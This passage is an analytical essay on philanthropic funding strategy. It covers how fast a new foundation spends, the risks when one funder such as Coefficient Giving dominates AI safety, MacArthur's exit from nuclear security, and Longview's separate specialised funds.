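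After that announcement, one critic argued in an online discussion that the Foundation should spend much faster whatever it believed about the future, and wanted the whole $25 billion pledge spent within about two years. The critic reasoned that if OpenAI keeps growing, the Foundation's wealth will grow faster than its staff can give it away. If AI transforms the world, money held back until afterwards may come too late to matter. A crash could wipe out the fortune before anyone benefits from it.

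One reader replied that giving away billions well is very hard for a new foundation. Coefficient Giving and its predecessor directed about $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025 and didn't pass $1 billion in a single year until 2025. The reader preferred a public target, such as reaching 5% of assets by 2028. Another reader said grantees might rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 now, which is a good reason to wait only if the shares rise that much and the money is still useful then.

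None of this is an objection to breadth, since a foundation could spend $8 billion a year on alignment alone or $10 million a year on 20 fields. But spending quickly and covering many fields draw on the same staff. A new foundation that has to spend quickly can make a few very large grants or pass money to organisations that already employ experts, but it will struggle to open ten expert programmes at once.

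### When one funder dominates a field

If a funder concentrates on one field and few others join it, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving makes this argument about itself in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Technical safety research became more useful as AI systems improved, and Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on this and had to catch up. It was glad that a smaller funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been making its own grants.

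Some limits come from the donor. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, and some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy are a poor fit for it. In an online exchange after the 2024 US election, a staff member said the real problem was a shortage of good right-of-centre proposals, since other donors were willing to fund them. A critic answered that people may not start such groups if they expect the largest funder to turn them down. It is hard to say who was right, because there is no record of the founders who never applied.

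In policy work, who gives the money can matter as much as how much they give. A group trying to influence European laws benefits from recognisably European funders, and a conservative group benefits from conservative ones. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees also want less than half their income to come from any one source. If such a group needs $4 million a year and has raised $1.5 million elsewhere, it will accept at most about $1.5 million from Good Ventures, leaving it $1 million short. Raising another $500,000 elsewhere would let it accept $500,000 more from Good Ventures, which would cover the shortfall.

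Coefficient Giving says that, for reasons like these, it can usually point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Coefficient Giving is trying to attract those donors, and it doesn't show how it calculated the estimate. But the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that a new donor should look for grants the largest funder can't make instead of adding to those it already makes.

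The Resolution grant is hard to reconcile with this advice. Resolution would have to raise more than $160 million elsewhere to get less than half its money from Coefficient Giving. That amount is close to what Longview's donors gave to all causes in the first half of 2026.

More funders will correct one another's blind spots only if they don't all think alike, and donors who learned about AI from the same people may overlook the same problems. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the culture of AI safety to a few early institutes, to online communities devoted to rational thinking, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They say this culture is partly responsible for the criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture".

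### What happened when MacArthur left

MacArthur's departure from nuclear security gives some idea of what a field loses when its dominant funder leaves. The foundation had supported the work for about four decades, and the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* described it as one of the field's largest and most important backers. By Toma's figures, it gave about $15 million of the $47 million that private donors contributed each year between 2014 and 2020, or roughly a third. Its share in a single year can be much higher, and *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, put it at nearly 60%.

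MacArthur told grantees in February 2021 that it was leaving the nuclear field. It then spent about $30 million over three years on a final round of grants, including $12.8 million in flexible support for ten organisations that the field relied on. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of the ten found some replacement money. A couple thought that they or the field were in crisis, a couple were confident, and most were anxious but hopeful. A few grantees of a related programme said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave when money ran short.

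These findings come mainly from 62 interviews with grantees and outside experts, conducted for an evaluation that MacArthur published of its own programme. Grantees may speak carefully about a foundation that might fund them again. The interviews ended in July 2024, too soon to tell whether the organisations would survive. They also don't test Toma's prediction of a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Testing it would require counting the people who left and estimating how many would have left anyway.

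Total funding doesn't settle the matter either. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, cites data from a map of peace and security grants showing that this funding fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. MacArthur was still making grants then, so its final exit can't explain the drop.

New donors have filled part of the gap. Toma expected Longview to give about $10 million a year, which would have left the field roughly $5 million a year short. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that Longview, the Carnegie Corporation and two other funders started a joint fund in April 2025 with $10.2 million for two years. That is about $5 million a year, but it may not close the remaining gap, because some of it may be money Longview had already planned to give.

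Organisations with several funders coped better. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, hadn't expected MacArthur to leave but told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation was very stable. AI safety may be more exposed to the loss of one funder than nuclear security was. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, Longview's donors would replace only about a third of its expected $1 billion a year, even if they kept up their 2026 pace and moved all their money to the same grantees.

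### Do foundations that focus achieve more?

MacArthur also deliberately narrowed its work. Its four Big Bets paid out about $1.05 billion to 483 nonprofits. Inside Philanthropy concludes that this is "not always, but sometimes" a good way for a large foundation to give. Amir Pasic, a dean at Indiana University's school of philanthropy, thinks big bets suit urgent problems where waiting is hard to defend. Others in philanthropy argue that hard social problems need patient support and may not respond to a burst of money.

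This is weak evidence about whether focus works. Nobody can observe what MacArthur would have achieved if it had kept its 13 other areas, and there is no common measure for comparing a treaty on bomb material with a fall in the prison population. The programme was also less concentrated than its name suggests. MacArthur spread $130.2 million of nuclear grants across 94 organisations, an average of about $1.4 million each. The whole nuclear Big Bet was smaller than the single grant to Resolution. A better study would compare foundations that narrowed their work with similar ones that didn't, and measure the same results in both groups. It would also have to account for the possibility that foundations narrow their work because it is going badly.

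The exit was also partly a result of focusing. To concentrate on four fields, MacArthur had to leave many others, and grantees in those fields also lost a funder. A foundation that keeps searching for the single best cause may do this harm every time it changes its mind.

### Specialised funds and general funders

Many separate funders can cover a broad field without any of them needing to understand all of it. Longview Philanthropy offers major donors private funds for advanced AI, nuclear weapons policy and digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally). It began 2026 with six grant-makers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, and a donor can support one team without supporting the others.

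One reader of Longview's announcement did exactly that, endorsing the Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund. The reader expected the Frontier AI Fund to find AI safety charities where extra money would do a lot of good. The reader worried that the Digital Sentience Fund would support miscellaneous research and recruit people broadly, without first asking what would prevent an AI takeover or make the distant future go well, but called this view "weakly held" and admitted not having looked closely.

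The fund's manager replied that the goal was to make the long-term future go well, and that preventing a takeover also mattered but got less weight. The manager and the reader disagreed mainly about how to achieve that goal. The manager thought broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to influence how society eventually treats digital minds. The reader expected the recruits to study whether today's AI systems are conscious and doubted that anyone could redirect them later, so he or she considered recruiting them to have about zero value. Another participant argued that society's choices will depend on politics, so a community with a reputation for good research is valuable now. The reader conceded that it was unclear what people should be doing at this stage.

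The two funds were easy to judge separately because Longview keeps them apart. If they were pooled, the reader would have had to support both digital sentience and AI safety, or neither. But the manager of a fund reserved for one cause can't move money to a better opportunity elsewhere. Donors have to compare the separate funds themselves, and they usually know less than the staff do. Coefficient Giving compromises by giving each team its own subject. This provides specialist knowledge and lets senior staff move money between subjects, but nearly all the teams still depend on the same donors.

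Specialisation alone doesn't protect grantees from losing their funder. Suppose five fields each need $100 million a year, and every funder has a 5% chance of leaving in any given year. If one general funder pays for everything, there is a 5% chance that all five fields lose all their money. If five specialists each pay for one field, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one field loses everything, though it is very unlikely that all five do. The average loss is $25 million a year in both cases. A grantee is safer only when several funders share its field, so that others remain if one leaves. But then each field needs two or more sets of expert grant-makers, and Coefficient Giving is already struggling to find enough for one set.
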